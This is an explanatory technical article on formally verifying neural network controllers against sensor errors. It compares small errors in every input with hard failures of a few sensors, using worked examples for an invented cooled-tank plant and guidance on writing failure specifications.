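# Verifying neural network controllers against sensor errors: every input at once or a few failed sensors

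## What a verifier proves about a neural network controller

A neural network controller is a program that turns sensor readings into an action, such as a steering angle or a valve position. Training sets its internal numbers, often thousands of them, so there is no written rule for an engineer to inspect. A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a set of possible inputs and a property the output should have, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set.

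Testing cannot prove this, because a test covers one input and the set usually contains infinitely many. Even a search designed to find a bad input can miss it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example from handwritten-digit recognition. They ran a standard attack that follows the network's gradient for 200 steps and restarts from ten random points, looking for a small change to an image of an eight that would alter the network's answer. The attack found none, but an exhaustive search then found a change of the permitted size that made the network classify the image as a two.

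### The controller as a function

The working example is an invented plant. Twelve sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows around a cooled tank, and a controller sets the cooling valve anywhere from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). Each reading is scaled from 0 at the bottom of its sensor's range to 1 at the top. The controller is a function $f$ that maps the twelve readings to one valve setting.

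The network is a stack of layers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard layer as a linear step followed by a simple nonlinear one. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds the results and a constant. If the neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), it replaces a negative total with zero. For example, a controller could have two layers of sixteen such neurons, followed by a weighted sum that gives the valve opening.

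Each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its total unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to reason about. The number of patterns makes verification hard, since 32 neurons allow up to $2^{32}$, or more than four billion.

The best-known real case is not much bigger. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its prototype uses 45 networks, each with five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, 300 ReLU neurons and five outputs, one for each turn advisory. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for ReLU networks and tested it on this prototype. A follow-up, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), describes the network as the system's controller. Researchers still use these networks to benchmark their tools.

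### The verification question

Liu and colleagues state the question in one line:

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y.$$

Here $X$ is the perturbation set, the set of corrupted readings the engineer wants to cover, and $Y$ is the set of acceptable actions. Suppose the tank is running hot. With every sensor working, the controller receives a nominal reading $x_0$ and opens the valve to 0.8. The engineer decides that any opening of at least 0.6 would still be safe. The verifier checks whether the property $f(x) \ge 0.6$ holds for every $x$ in $X$.

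*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that in practice a verifier checks whether a counterexample exists, which here is a reading in $X$ for which the valve opens to less than 0.6. Showing that there is no such reading proves the property.

The proof covers only the readings in $X$, so the choice of $X$ matters as much as the proof. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) treats the bound on tolerated error as a formal interface between the sensors and the network. One team can guarantee that sensor errors stay within the bound while another separately proves that the network tolerates any error within it. This division of work is sound only if the bound describes the errors the sensors actually make.

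### Local robustness and the L-infinity box

Most published checks are for local robustness, meaning that the output stays acceptable for all inputs near one nominal input. An acceptable output is the label given to the nominal input for an image classifier, and a valve opening of at least 0.6 for the tank.

"Near" needs a definition, and the usual one is the L-infinity box:

$$X = \{x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every sensor } i\}.$$

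The name comes from the L-infinity norm, which measures a vector by its largest entry. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, each of the twelve readings may be off by up to two percent of its range in either direction, and all twelve may be off at once. The box has $2^{12} = 4096$ corners. Testing them would be enough for a linear function, but a ReLU network bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, so its lowest valve opening may lie inside the box.

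The box is popular partly because it is convenient. Liu and colleagues note that other norms would also work, but that the L-infinity norm (like the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the errors) leads to linear constraints, which solvers handle well. The box also treats the inputs as independent, so whatever the error in sensor 3, sensor 4 can still take any value in its interval. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, observe that this independence makes plain interval arithmetic exact for the sums in the first layer.

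*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) traces many of the verification techniques to computer vision and machine learning, where the concern was adversarial examples, images with changes that are often too small to notice but change a classifier's answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method for making them and linked $\varepsilon$ to the precision of the input features. The method changes every pixel by the same amount. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) states the underlying assumption that the attack is equally strong in every input dimension, which amounts to measuring the change with the L-infinity norm.

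One shared $\varepsilon$ is reasonable for pixels. They have the same unit and usually come from the same camera, and an attacker wants a faint change spread over the whole picture. The case for sharing is weaker with a thermocouple, a pressure gauge and a flow meter, which have much less in common. Rescaling each reading, or giving each sensor its own interval width, fixes the mismatch of units but still assumes that errors are small and may occur in every sensor at once.

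Some papers use other sets. Cheng and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute errors, so a large error in one input leaves less room for error in the others. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two benchmarks that include checks that disturb only some of the inputs. One, from Collins Aerospace, uses a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data; its robustness checks change between 2 and 16 inputs, by 5% to 40%. The other uses an image classifier and changes anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528. Those pixels are chosen at random beforehand, so a proof covers only the chosen pixels. This is weaker than a proof for a k-of-n set, in which any k of the n inputs may be wrong.

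### How a verifier looks for a proof

Bound propagation takes the whole box through the network layer by layer, bounding each neuron's value. Gowal and colleagues use the simplest form, interval bound propagation, which describes each layer's input by a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A linear step with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns these into $W\mu + b$ and $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a neuron in the tank controller has twelve weights of size 0.5, some positive and some negative, and a nominal total of 0.30. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the radius is $12 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.12$, so the total lies between 0.18 and 0.42 and the neuron is certainly on. With $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the total lies between −0.06 and 0.66, so the neuron may be on or off. The ReLU then cuts the interval to $[0, 0.66]$, which is passed to the next layer. The proof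 is complete if the lower bound on the valve opening is at least 0.6.

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds can be very loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. If the next layer adds these two results, the true answer is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats the two results as independent, though both depend on the same inputs. Stronger methods keep each bound as a linear function of the original readings, so terms like $x_2$ here can cancel. When even those bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller boxes, or into separate cases for a neuron being on and off, and bounds each piece separately. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging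 Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that their tool can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best tools in the 2025 competition had converged on this combination. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next edition of the annual contest for July 2026.

Mixed-integer programming instead hands the whole network to a general-purpose optimiser as a list of constraints. The box is already a list of linear inequalities, and so is each layer's weighted sum. The on-off behaviour is the awkward part. Tjeng and colleagues first compute bounds on every neuron's total. A neuron that is always on or always off within the box needs no special treatment. For one that could be either, with total $t$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $y$, they add a variable $a$ that must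 be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge t, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le t - l(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = t$, and $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. The optimiser can then search the box for the reading that gives the smallest valve opening. Solving time depends heavily on good initial bounds. When Tjeng and colleagues computed them over all valid inputs rather than the small box, the average solving time on one digit classifier rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds. Their full method handled networks of more than 100,000 ReLUs.

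### Verified, counterexample, unknown

"Verified" means that the property holds for every reading in the perturbation set. A verifier is sound if it never gives this answer wrongly. "Counterexample" comes with a specific reading that breaks the property, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that the verifier neither proved the property nor found a counterexample. This result is not evidence that the controller is safe or unsafe, because the property may hold even when the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it.

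Given enough time, a complete verifier always decides whether a property holds. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete, while mixed-integer programming and exhaustive branch-and-bound are complete for ReLU networks. *Reluplex* established that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The original ACAS Xu checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Tjeng and colleagues remark that a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one under a time limit.

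The scoring rules of the 2025 competition roughly reflect how specialists value these answers. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an "unknown" result or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

Some tools still gave wrong answers. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently, so they scored the contest twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance let more counterexamples count, which turned some claimed proofs into errors. Three of the seven tools had wrong or unsupported answers under the strict rule, and five did under the tolerant one. SobolBox had by far the most, but it works by sampling, and its developer describes its "proofs" as unsound. A method that is sound on paper can therefore still give wrong answers when it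 runs as a program. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving slightly more than the plant needs, such as a valve opening of 0.601 where 0.600 would do.

### One decision or the whole loop

Everything so far concerns a single decision: one reading goes in and one action comes out. A controller in service makes such decisions over and over, and each action changes the readings that follow. The controller and the physical system together form the closed loop. Li and colleagues write it as

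$$x_{t+1} = g(x_t, \pi(x_t)),$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the system at step $t$, $\pi$ is the controller and $g$ is a model of the physics.

A closed-loop check tests the behaviour of the whole system, such as whether a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time. It is harder than checking a single decision and, unlike that check, needs the model $g$. Everett explains that any slack in the bounds on one action carries over into the next set of possible readings, so the slack compounds with every step.

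Neither kind of check can replace the other. A proof that the valve opens to at least 0.6 at this moment does not show that the tank stays below its temperature limit for the next ten minutes. A counterexample to that single decision does not show that the tank will overheat either, because one bad valve setting may do no harm if the controller corrects it at the next reading. When engineers see the word "verified", it most often refers to local robustness, which covers only one decision.

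Suppose a sound verifier returns "verified" for the tank controller with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Then the valve still opens far enough if all twelve sensors drift by up to two percent of their range, in any combination. Now suppose a wire breaks on one temperature sensor, and its reading drops from 0.70 to 0 while the other eleven stay exact. The proof does not cover this case, because the reading is off by 0.70 and the proof covers errors only up to 0.02.

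## How small errors everywhere differ from large errors in a few sensors

A broken wire calls for a different perturbation set. In the k-of-n set, any $k$ of the $n$ sensors may be wrong by as much as their range allows, and the rest keep their nominal values. If sensor $i$ can read anything from $a_i$ to $b_i$, the set is

$$S_k = \{x : a_i \le x_i \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i, \ \text{ and } x_i \ne x_{0,i} \text{ for at most } k \text{ sensors}\}.$$

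Mathematicians call this an L0 ball, after the L0 norm, which counts the nonzero entries of a vector regardless of their size. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) use the same definition for images in *FOCUSBRANCH*, counting a colour pixel as one entry although it consists of three numbers. An engineer could likewise count a unit that reports three numbers as one sensor.

With twelve sensors and $k=1$, the set is twelve line segments that cross at the nominal reading. With $k=2$, it is 66 flat rectangles. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, treat each piece as a separate box, in which the chosen entries take their full range and the others stay at their nominal values. They also use the fact that a proof for one group of entries covers every smaller group inside it.

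The idea predates neural network verification. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) traces it to Bertsimas and Sim, who worked on linear programs with uncertain coefficients. They thought it unlikely that all the coefficients in a constraint would reach their worst values together, so they guarded only against a limited number doing so.

### When one proof covers the other

A proof over one set also holds for any subset of it, so it matters whether the box contains $S_k$ or $S_k$ contains the box.

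Let $R_i$ be the distance from sensor $i$'s nominal reading to the farther end of its range. A hard failure can put the reading anywhere in that range, so it can shift the reading by as much as $R_i$. The box therefore contains $S_k$ only if $\varepsilon \ge R_i$ for every sensor $i$. If a failed reading is known to be off by at most some smaller amount $\delta$, the box covers such failures whenever $\delta \le \varepsilon$. Conversely, $S_k$ contains the box only if $k=n$, because the box includes readings in which all $n$ sensors are slightly off.

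In every other case, each set contains readings that the other lacks. A network can behave well on all of one set and badly on readings found only in the other, so neither proof implies the other. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) makes the same distinction for other norms, where robustness to two balls is just robustness to the larger one if it contains the other.

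A counterexample for one error set doesn't apply to the other either, unless the input lies in both sets. A counterexample from the box, with twelve slightly wrong sensor readings, is no evidence that the controller would mishandle a broken wire.

### Two linear controllers

Two simple controllers for the tank show how much verification results can differ between small errors in every sensor and large errors in a few. To simplify the arithmetic, let every reading now range from −1 to 1, with a nominal value of 0. On this scale, an error of 0.15 is 7.5 percent of a sensor's range, and a hard failure can move a reading by 1. Each controller multiplies the readings by fixed weights, adds them up and adds 0.8, the nominal valve opening. The opening must stay within 0.2 of that nominal value.

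Controller A relies mostly on two sensors, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and gives the other ten a weight of 0.04 each. Controller B gives each of the twelve sensors a weight of 0.12.

In the worst case for A under the box with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, all twelve readings are wrong by 0.15, each in the direction that adds to the change in the opening. A's weights add up to 1.3, so the opening changes by $0.15 \times 1.3 = 0.195$ and A passes. B's weights add up to 1.44, so the change is 0.216 and B fails.

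Now suppose one sensor fails completely while the other eleven stay exact. If A loses its main sensor, its valve opening changes by 0.6 and can drop from 0.8 to 0.2. B's opening changes by only 0.12, whichever sensor fails. So A fails this check and B passes, the reverse of the box result.

A passes the box check up to $\varepsilon = 0.153$ and B up to 0.138, so an engineer who ran only that check would think the controllers were similar, with A slightly better. But when one sensor fails, A's worst change is five times B's. B also has limits, since two failures can change its opening by 0.24, which is too much. Only two of A's sensors make it fragile. Any five of its ten minor sensors can fail together and the opening still changes by no more than 0.2.

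### The general formulas

For a linear controller with weights $w_i$, an error $e_i$ in each reading changes the output by $\sum_i w_i e_i$. In the box, every error can have size $\varepsilon$ and the worst possible sign, so the largest change is

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

In the k-of-n set only $k$ errors are nonzero. The most that sensor $i$ can contribute by itself is $|w_i| R_i$, and the worst case picks the $k$ sensors with the largest contributions. If $c_{(1)} \ge c_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the values of $|w_i| R_i$ in descending order, the largest change is at most

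$$c_{(1)} + c_{(2)} + \dots + c_{(k)}.$$

This is exact when every nominal reading sits in the middle of its range, as it does for A and B. When a reading is off centre, it can be wrong by more in one direction than the other, so the largest drop and the largest rise in the output need separate sums. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example with the function $2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$, where each input lies between −1 and 1. At the nominal input $(-0.3, 0, 0.65)$, the function equals 3.95. The first input can lower the result by at most 1.4, the second by 3 and the third by 11.55. If any two inputs can be wrong, the lowest value is $3.95 - 3 - 11.55 = -10.6$.

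The box formula depends on the total weight, while the formula for one failure depends on the largest weighted range. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, connect this to training. The best protection against L-infinity errors is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to zero. Against an attacker who pays for the total size of the changes, and so tends to concentrate them in a few inputs, it is a penalty on the largest weight, which evens the weights out. They measure evenness by

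$$E = \frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{n \max_i |w_i|},$$

which runs from $1/n$, when a single sensor has all the weight, to 1, when the weights are equal in size. A scores 0.18 and B scores 1. When every $R_i$ is 1, one hard failure does more damage than the box exactly when $\varepsilon n E < 1$. That product is 0.325 for A and 1.8 for B.

In tests on spam and on malware in PDF files, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight, which encourages even weights, held up best as the attacker changed more features. Even weights were a less reliable sign of robustness for the PDF files, where the simulated attacker could only increase feature values. The same caution applies to a sensor that can fail in only one direction. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that, on handwritten digits, linear classifiers with more zero weights tended to resist L-infinity attacks better,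 but not attacks measured by Euclidean distance.

This suggests that tuning a linear controller to pass box checks may push it towards A's design, though it doesn't have to. If B's weights shrink from 0.12 to 0.11, its worst change is 0.198 in the box and 0.11 under one failure, so it passes both checks. However, it also responds less strongly to real changes in the tank.

Some tasks allow no such compromise. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) compares a classifier that uses one strong feature with another that adds up many weak ones. The first withstands small errors everywhere but fails when its one feature changes a lot, while the second is vulnerable to small errors everywhere but can tolerate one large change. The paper proves that every classifier for this task has an error rate of at least one half, averaged over the two kinds of attack. The proof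 covers one artificial data distribution, which the tank does not obviously resemble.

Trained networks can show a gap like A's. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports on four image classifiers trained against L-infinity errors, whose accuracy on unaltered images was between 84.6% and 92.4%. When an attacker could change any 20 pixels, their accuracy fell to between 5.3% and 6.7%. An ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy fell to zero, so the L-infinity training helped a little. These figures come from attacks, so the true worst-case accuracy could be lower.

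### One failure plus ordinary noise

Real sensors are never exact, so a more realistic set lets $k$ readings fail while the others stay within $\varepsilon$ of nominal. For a linear controller, start with the box and then let $k$ sensors go from an error of $\varepsilon$ to an error of $R_i$. The largest change is then at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \;+\; \text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest values of } |w_i|(R_i - \varepsilon),$$

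provided that $\varepsilon$ is no larger than any $R_i$. With one failure and noise of 0.05 on the other sensors, B changes by $0.12 + 11 \times 0.12 \times 0.05 = 0.186$ and still passes. A changes by $0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.7 = 0.635$.

The table compares the largest change in valve opening under each set of errors with the limit of 0.2. These values don't account for the valve's end stops.

| Errors allowed | Controller A | Controller B |
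|---|---|---|
| All readings off by up to 0.15 | 0.195, passes | 0.216, fails |
| One hard failure, others exact | 0.600, fails | 0.120, passes |
| Two hard failures, others exact | 0.900, fails | 0.240, fails |
| One hard failure, others off by up to 0.05 | 0.635, fails | 0.186, passes |
| All readings anywhere in range | 1.300, fails | 1.440, fails |

A proof for the mixed set also covers the box with the same $\varepsilon$ and the k-of-n set, because the mixed set contains both. Separate proofs for the box and the k-of-n set don't cover the mixed set. For example, the version of B with weights of 0.11 passes the box check at 0.15 and the check for one failure, but one failure combined with noise of 0.15 on the other sensors changes its opening by 0.29. The original B tolerates noise of 0.138 when every sensor works, but only about 0.06 once one has failed.

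### What changes in a ReLU network

For small errors, these formulas can be a fair approximation of a real network, with its slopes measured at the nominal reading as the weights. But a large error may switch neurons on or off, which changes the slopes.

A one-neuron network is enough to show it:

$$f(x) = 0.8 - \max(0,\; x_1 - 0.5).$$

At the nominal reading the neuron's total is −0.5, so the neuron is off and the slope is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$ the total stays between −0.65 and −0.35, so the neuron stays off and the valve doesn't move. If sensor 1 fails at the top of its range, the total is 0.5 and the valve closes to 0.3, which can't be predicted from the slopes at the nominal reading.

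They can also exaggerate. In the network

$$f(x) = 0.7 + \max(0,\; x_1 + 0.1) - \max(0,\; x_1 - 0.1),$$

the slope at nominal is 1, which predicts that a full failure would change the opening by 1. But the second neuron switches on at 0.1 and cancels any further rise, while the first switches off at −0.1 and stops any further fall. The opening never changes by more than 0.1.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how many neurons could switch in this way. In their robustly trained image classifiers, a significant fraction of the ReLUs provably never switched under small L-infinity errors. That number fell as the permitted error grew, and in one network it dropped sharply once the error passed 0.102. The counts don't transfer directly to sensor failures, because those classifiers faced errors in every pixel, but they show that a network can look nearly linear until the error passes a certain size.

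Linear controllers have another advantage over ReLU networks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the convex hull of the k-of-n set, the smallest convex set that contains it. For A and B, this is all readings between −1 and 1 whose absolute errors add up to at most $k$. Researchers in robust optimisation had already used this shape. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), which concerns structures under load, lists it as "budget uncertainty" and notes that it becomes the box when the budget covers every parameter.

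A linear function has the same extremes over a set as over its convex hull. With one failed sensor ($k=1$), the hull includes readings in which all twelve sensors are off by $1/12$, or about 0.083. Any linear controller on this scale that passes the check for one failure therefore also passes the box check at 0.083. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) makes a similar argument for guarantees in two norms, and notes that the networks it studies are only piecewise linear.

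That is enough to break the argument. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both measure coolant flow, and the network closes the valve only when both read above nominal:

$$f(x) = 0.8 - 10\,\max\bigl(0,\; \min(x_1, x_2)\bigr).$$

ReLU neurons can compute the minimum, since $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. If one sensor fails, the other still reads 0, so the minimum is at most 0 and the valve stays at 0.8 whatever the failed sensor reads. But if both readings are 0.05 too high, the valve closes to 0.3. The network tolerates the failure of either sensor alone but fails the box check at any $\varepsilon$ above 0.02.

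### Raising epsilon to cover failures

The box check can also cover hard failures if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. For A and B, that means $\varepsilon = 1$. The box then contains every failure of every combination of sensors, so a pass would show that the controller tolerates all of them.

The box now contains every reading the sensors can produce, so to pass, the controller would have to keep the valve between 0.6 and 1.0 whether the tank is overheating or cold. A linear controller could do that only if the absolute values of its weights added up to 0.2 or less, and it would then barely respond to the sensors. If the engineer also wants the valve below 0.3 when the tank is cold, no controller can meet both requirements. A counterexample here may be a correct response to a different situation. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen likewise note that an image classifier must fail the check over the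 full input range, because it doesn't give every image the same label.

Smaller increases cause a milder version of the same problem. To cover an error of 0.5 in any one sensor, the box must allow errors of 0.5 in all twelve. B's opening can then change by 0.72, so B fails badly, although an error of 0.5 in a single sensor would change the opening by only 0.06.

When only a few sensors can fail, nearly all of the full-range box is unnecessary to check. By Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's volume formula, the convex hull of the set for one failure in twelve sensors fills about one part in 479 million of the box, and the hull for two failures fills about one part in 117,000. But volume is only a rough guide to how hard a proof will be. In their experiments, a set with almost the same volume as the hull gave worse bounds than the full-range box once more than four pixels could change, because it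 had long sharp corners.

Their three-input example shows more clearly how using the full-range box can make a proof fail. The goal was to prove that a small ReLU network's output stays at or above zero when any two inputs are wrong. The lower bound on the output was −1 over the full-range box, so the proof failed. Over the two-failure set, the bound was 0.05, and the proof succeeded with the same treatment of the ReLUs.

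Cameras pose a related difficulty. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, observe that a slight change in camera angle could alter every pixel, and that norm bounds would have to be "vacuously loose" to cover it. The pixels change together in a pattern that norm bounds ignore.

A full-range box is still the right set for a property that should hold everywhere, such as a rule that the valve never closes completely. For a property tied to one situation, the engineer can widen only the intervals of the sensors that fail. Allowing one hard failure among twelve sensors gives twelve boxes to check, each with one full-range reading and eleven exact ones. B passes all twelve, and A fails the two in which one of its main sensors has failed.

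## Writing a specification for partial sensor failure

A partial-corruption specification describes the readings that a few faulty sensors could produce and the actions that would still be acceptable. Writing one takes knowledge that is usually spread across several people. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) describes a workflow that recent international standards recommend. A safety engineer writes a broad requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and a formal methods specialist encodes those limits for a verifier. They often have to repeat these steps, partly because they use different terms and misunderstand one another.

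Most examples below use controller B from the previous section, which has a weight of 0.12 on every sensor and valve limits of 0.6 and 1.0.

### List how each sensor fails

The best starting point is an engineering failure analysis, which lists the ways each part of the plant can break. Fault records, calibration logs and data sheets can supply what it leaves out. Seven types of failure cover most sensor faults.

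| Failure | Possible values in one reading | Pattern over several readings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Close to the true value | The error changes each time |
| Bias | Off by up to a fixed amount | The error stays the same |
| Drift | Off by up to the drift rate times the time since calibration | The error grows slowly in one direction |
| Stuck value | Anywhere in the range, or one known value | The value never changes |
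| Dropout | Whatever the electronics report without a signal, often zero | The value stays there until the signal returns |
| Spike | Anywhere in the range | Only one reading is wrong |
| Stale reading | Any value the quantity could have had at the last update | An old value repeats or arrives late |

Some of these sets need a calculation. If a sensor drifts by at most $r$ per month and $T$ months have passed since calibration, its reading lies within $rT$ of the true value. If a reading is $d$ seconds old and the quantity changes by at most $v$ per second, the reading lies within $vd$ of the current true value.

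All seven failures produce readings within the sensor's full range, as long as the electronics can't report a value outside it. The simplest specification gives each failed sensor its full range, so one proof covers every row of the table. The narrower sets become useful when that proof fails. Suppose a linear controller puts a weight of 0.25 on one temperature sensor. A hard failure can change the valve opening by 0.25, which is too much. But if the only plausible failure is a reading up to ten seconds old, and the tank's temperature changes by at most 0.02 per second, the error is at most 0.2 and the opening changes by at most 0.05.

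The narrower proof is only as reliable as the evidence for the limits it assumes. A physical limit, such as how fast a full tank can heat up, is stronger evidence than the largest error in last year's log.

Dropout needs care because "zero" can mean several things. On B's scale, 0 is the nominal reading, so a specification that sets a dead sensor to 0 tests nothing. Zero can also mean the bottom of the sensor's physical range, which is −1, or zero current. Many industrial sensors send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, and a broken wire carries none. If 4 milliamperes corresponds to −1 and 20 to 1, zero current corresponds to −1.5, which is below the sensor's range.

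The code that scales the readings determines what the network then receives. If that code clips everything below −1, a specification that reaches down to −1.5 includes inputs the network can never receive. Without clipping, a specification that stops at −1 leaves out the broken wire. For B, a reading of −1.5 lowers the valve opening by 0.18, which is acceptable on its own, but noise of 0.05 on the other eleven sensors can lower it by another 0.066, to 0.554.

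One way to avoid this mistake is to write the failure in the sensor's raw units and put the scaling and clipping in front of the network as extra layers. Fink and colleagues note that engineers can often handle nonlinear steps by modifying the network, provided that the verifier supports the operations. Clipping needs only two ReLUs:

$$\text{clip}(x) = -1 + \max(0,\, x+1) - \max(0,\, x-1).$$

### Trace each sensor to the network's inputs

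A verifier works with network inputs, which often don't match one to one with the sensors that can fail. A network may receive the latest temperature, a smoothed temperature and the rate of change, all from one thermometer. Many controllers also receive past readings.

Suppose a version of controller A receives the last five readings from each of its twelve sensors, 60 inputs in total, and splits each sensor's weight equally among that sensor's five readings. A's main sensor had a weight of 0.6, so each of its inputs now has a weight of 0.12. If the specification lets any one of the 60 inputs be wrong, the opening changes by at most 0.12 and A passes. But when the main sensor breaks and stays broken, all five of its inputs are wrong and the opening can change by 0.6.

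Letting any five of the 60 inputs fail would cover this case, but it would also cover five different sensors that each give one bad reading. There are 5,461,512 ways to choose five inputs from 60, and only twelve of them correspond to a single broken sensor. It is better to record which sensors each input depends on. If $D(j)$ is that set for input $j$, then the failure of a group of sensors $F$ affects the inputs

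$$J(F) = \{\, j : D(j) \text{ contains at least one sensor in } F \,\}.$$

An input computed from two sensors, such as a pressure difference, belongs to the list for both.

Filters raise a further problem, because an error in the raw reading also causes an error in the filter's output. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of its old value and adds 20% of the new reading. A one-reading spike of size 1 changes the raw input by 1 and the smoothed input by 0.2, in the same direction. If the controller detects sudden changes by subtracting one input from the other, the spike changes the difference by 0.8. A box with separate intervals for the two inputs also contains a raw error of 1 with a smoothed error of −0.2, which would change the difference by 1.2. A proof that covers the whole box is still valid, but the attempt to find one may fail because of a combination of errors that can't occur.

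Since this filter is linear, it too can go in front of the network as an extra layer. The verifier then computes the smoothed value from the raw readings. The drawback is that the engineer now verifies a different file from the one that runs in the plant. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *VNN-LIB 2.0* about merging several networks into one before verification. Running the verified and deployed versions on the same recorded readings is a simple way to catch a conversion error.

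### Choose which sensors may fail together

An engineer may name one sensor, perhaps because it sits in a hot part of the plant and breaks often. This gives the smallest perturbation set and the weakest result. If the failure analysis gives no reason to single out a sensor, the k-of-n set is the natural choice.

Neither is enough if the sensors share equipment. Suppose the tank's twelve sensors draw power from three supplies, with four sensors on each. Losing one supply is a common-cause failure that disables all four of its sensors at once. If those four drop to −1, B's opening falls by 0.48, to 0.32, even though B passes the check for any single failure. A k-of-n set with $k=4$ would cover this failure, but it contains 495 groups of four sensors. The engineer can instead list the three supply groups, which needs only three boxes, and add a separate box for each of the twelve single failures.

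Besides a power supply, sensors may share a signal converter, a data cable, a pipe that can freeze, or a technician who calibrates them all with the same faulty instrument. A wiring diagram shows only some of these connections.

Checking larger groups of failed sensors normally covers smaller groups too, as the previous section explained for sensors that may take any value in their range. This no longer holds when a failed sensor can't read its nominal value. Consider a linear controller with a nominal opening of 0.8, a weight of 0.28 on sensor 1 and a weight of −0.09 on each of the other eleven. Suppose that a failed sensor always reads −1 and that exactly two sensors fail. If sensor 1 is one of them, the opening is $0.8 - 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.61$. If it isn't, the opening is 0.98. The controller therefore passes for all 66 pairs. But when sensor 1 fails alone, no other error offsets its effect,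 and the opening drops to 0.52.

An engineer who uses a fixed failure value should therefore also include every smaller number of failures. For up to two failures among twelve sensors, that means one box with no failures, twelve with one and 66 with two. Alternatively, the engineer can widen the failed interval to include the sensor's healthy readings. The 66 two-failure boxes then cover the cases with fewer failures, but they also include partly wrong readings that a dead sensor may never produce.

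### Choose how long the failure lasts

When a network receives several past readings, the specification must also state which of them are wrong. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) define four patterns of error for networks that estimate battery charge and the remaining life of turbine engines. They call each measured quantity a feature and each time step an instance.

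The table applies their patterns to a version of B with five readings per sensor and a weight of 0.024 on each of its 60 inputs. In the last column, every wrong input may take any value in its range.

| Pattern | What is wrong | Inputs affected | Largest change in opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature, single instance (SFSI) | One sensor at one time step | 1 | 0.024 |
| Single feature, all instances (SFAI) | One sensor throughout | 5 | 0.120 |
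| Multifeature, single instance (MFSI) | Every sensor at one time step | 12 | 0.288 |
| Multifeature, all instances (MFAI) | Every sensor throughout | 60 | 1.440 |

A spike fits SFSI, and a sensor that drifts or sticks fits SFAI. One corrupted message that carries all twelve readings fits MFSI. Ordinary noise fits MFAI, which is the L-infinity box over the whole window.

"Multifeature" here means all features. SFAI covers one broken sensor and MFAI covers all twelve, so the engineer has to write the set for two broken sensors separately. The patterns also don't specify which sensor or time step is wrong, so covering every possibility takes 60 boxes for SFSI, twelve for SFAI and five for MFSI.

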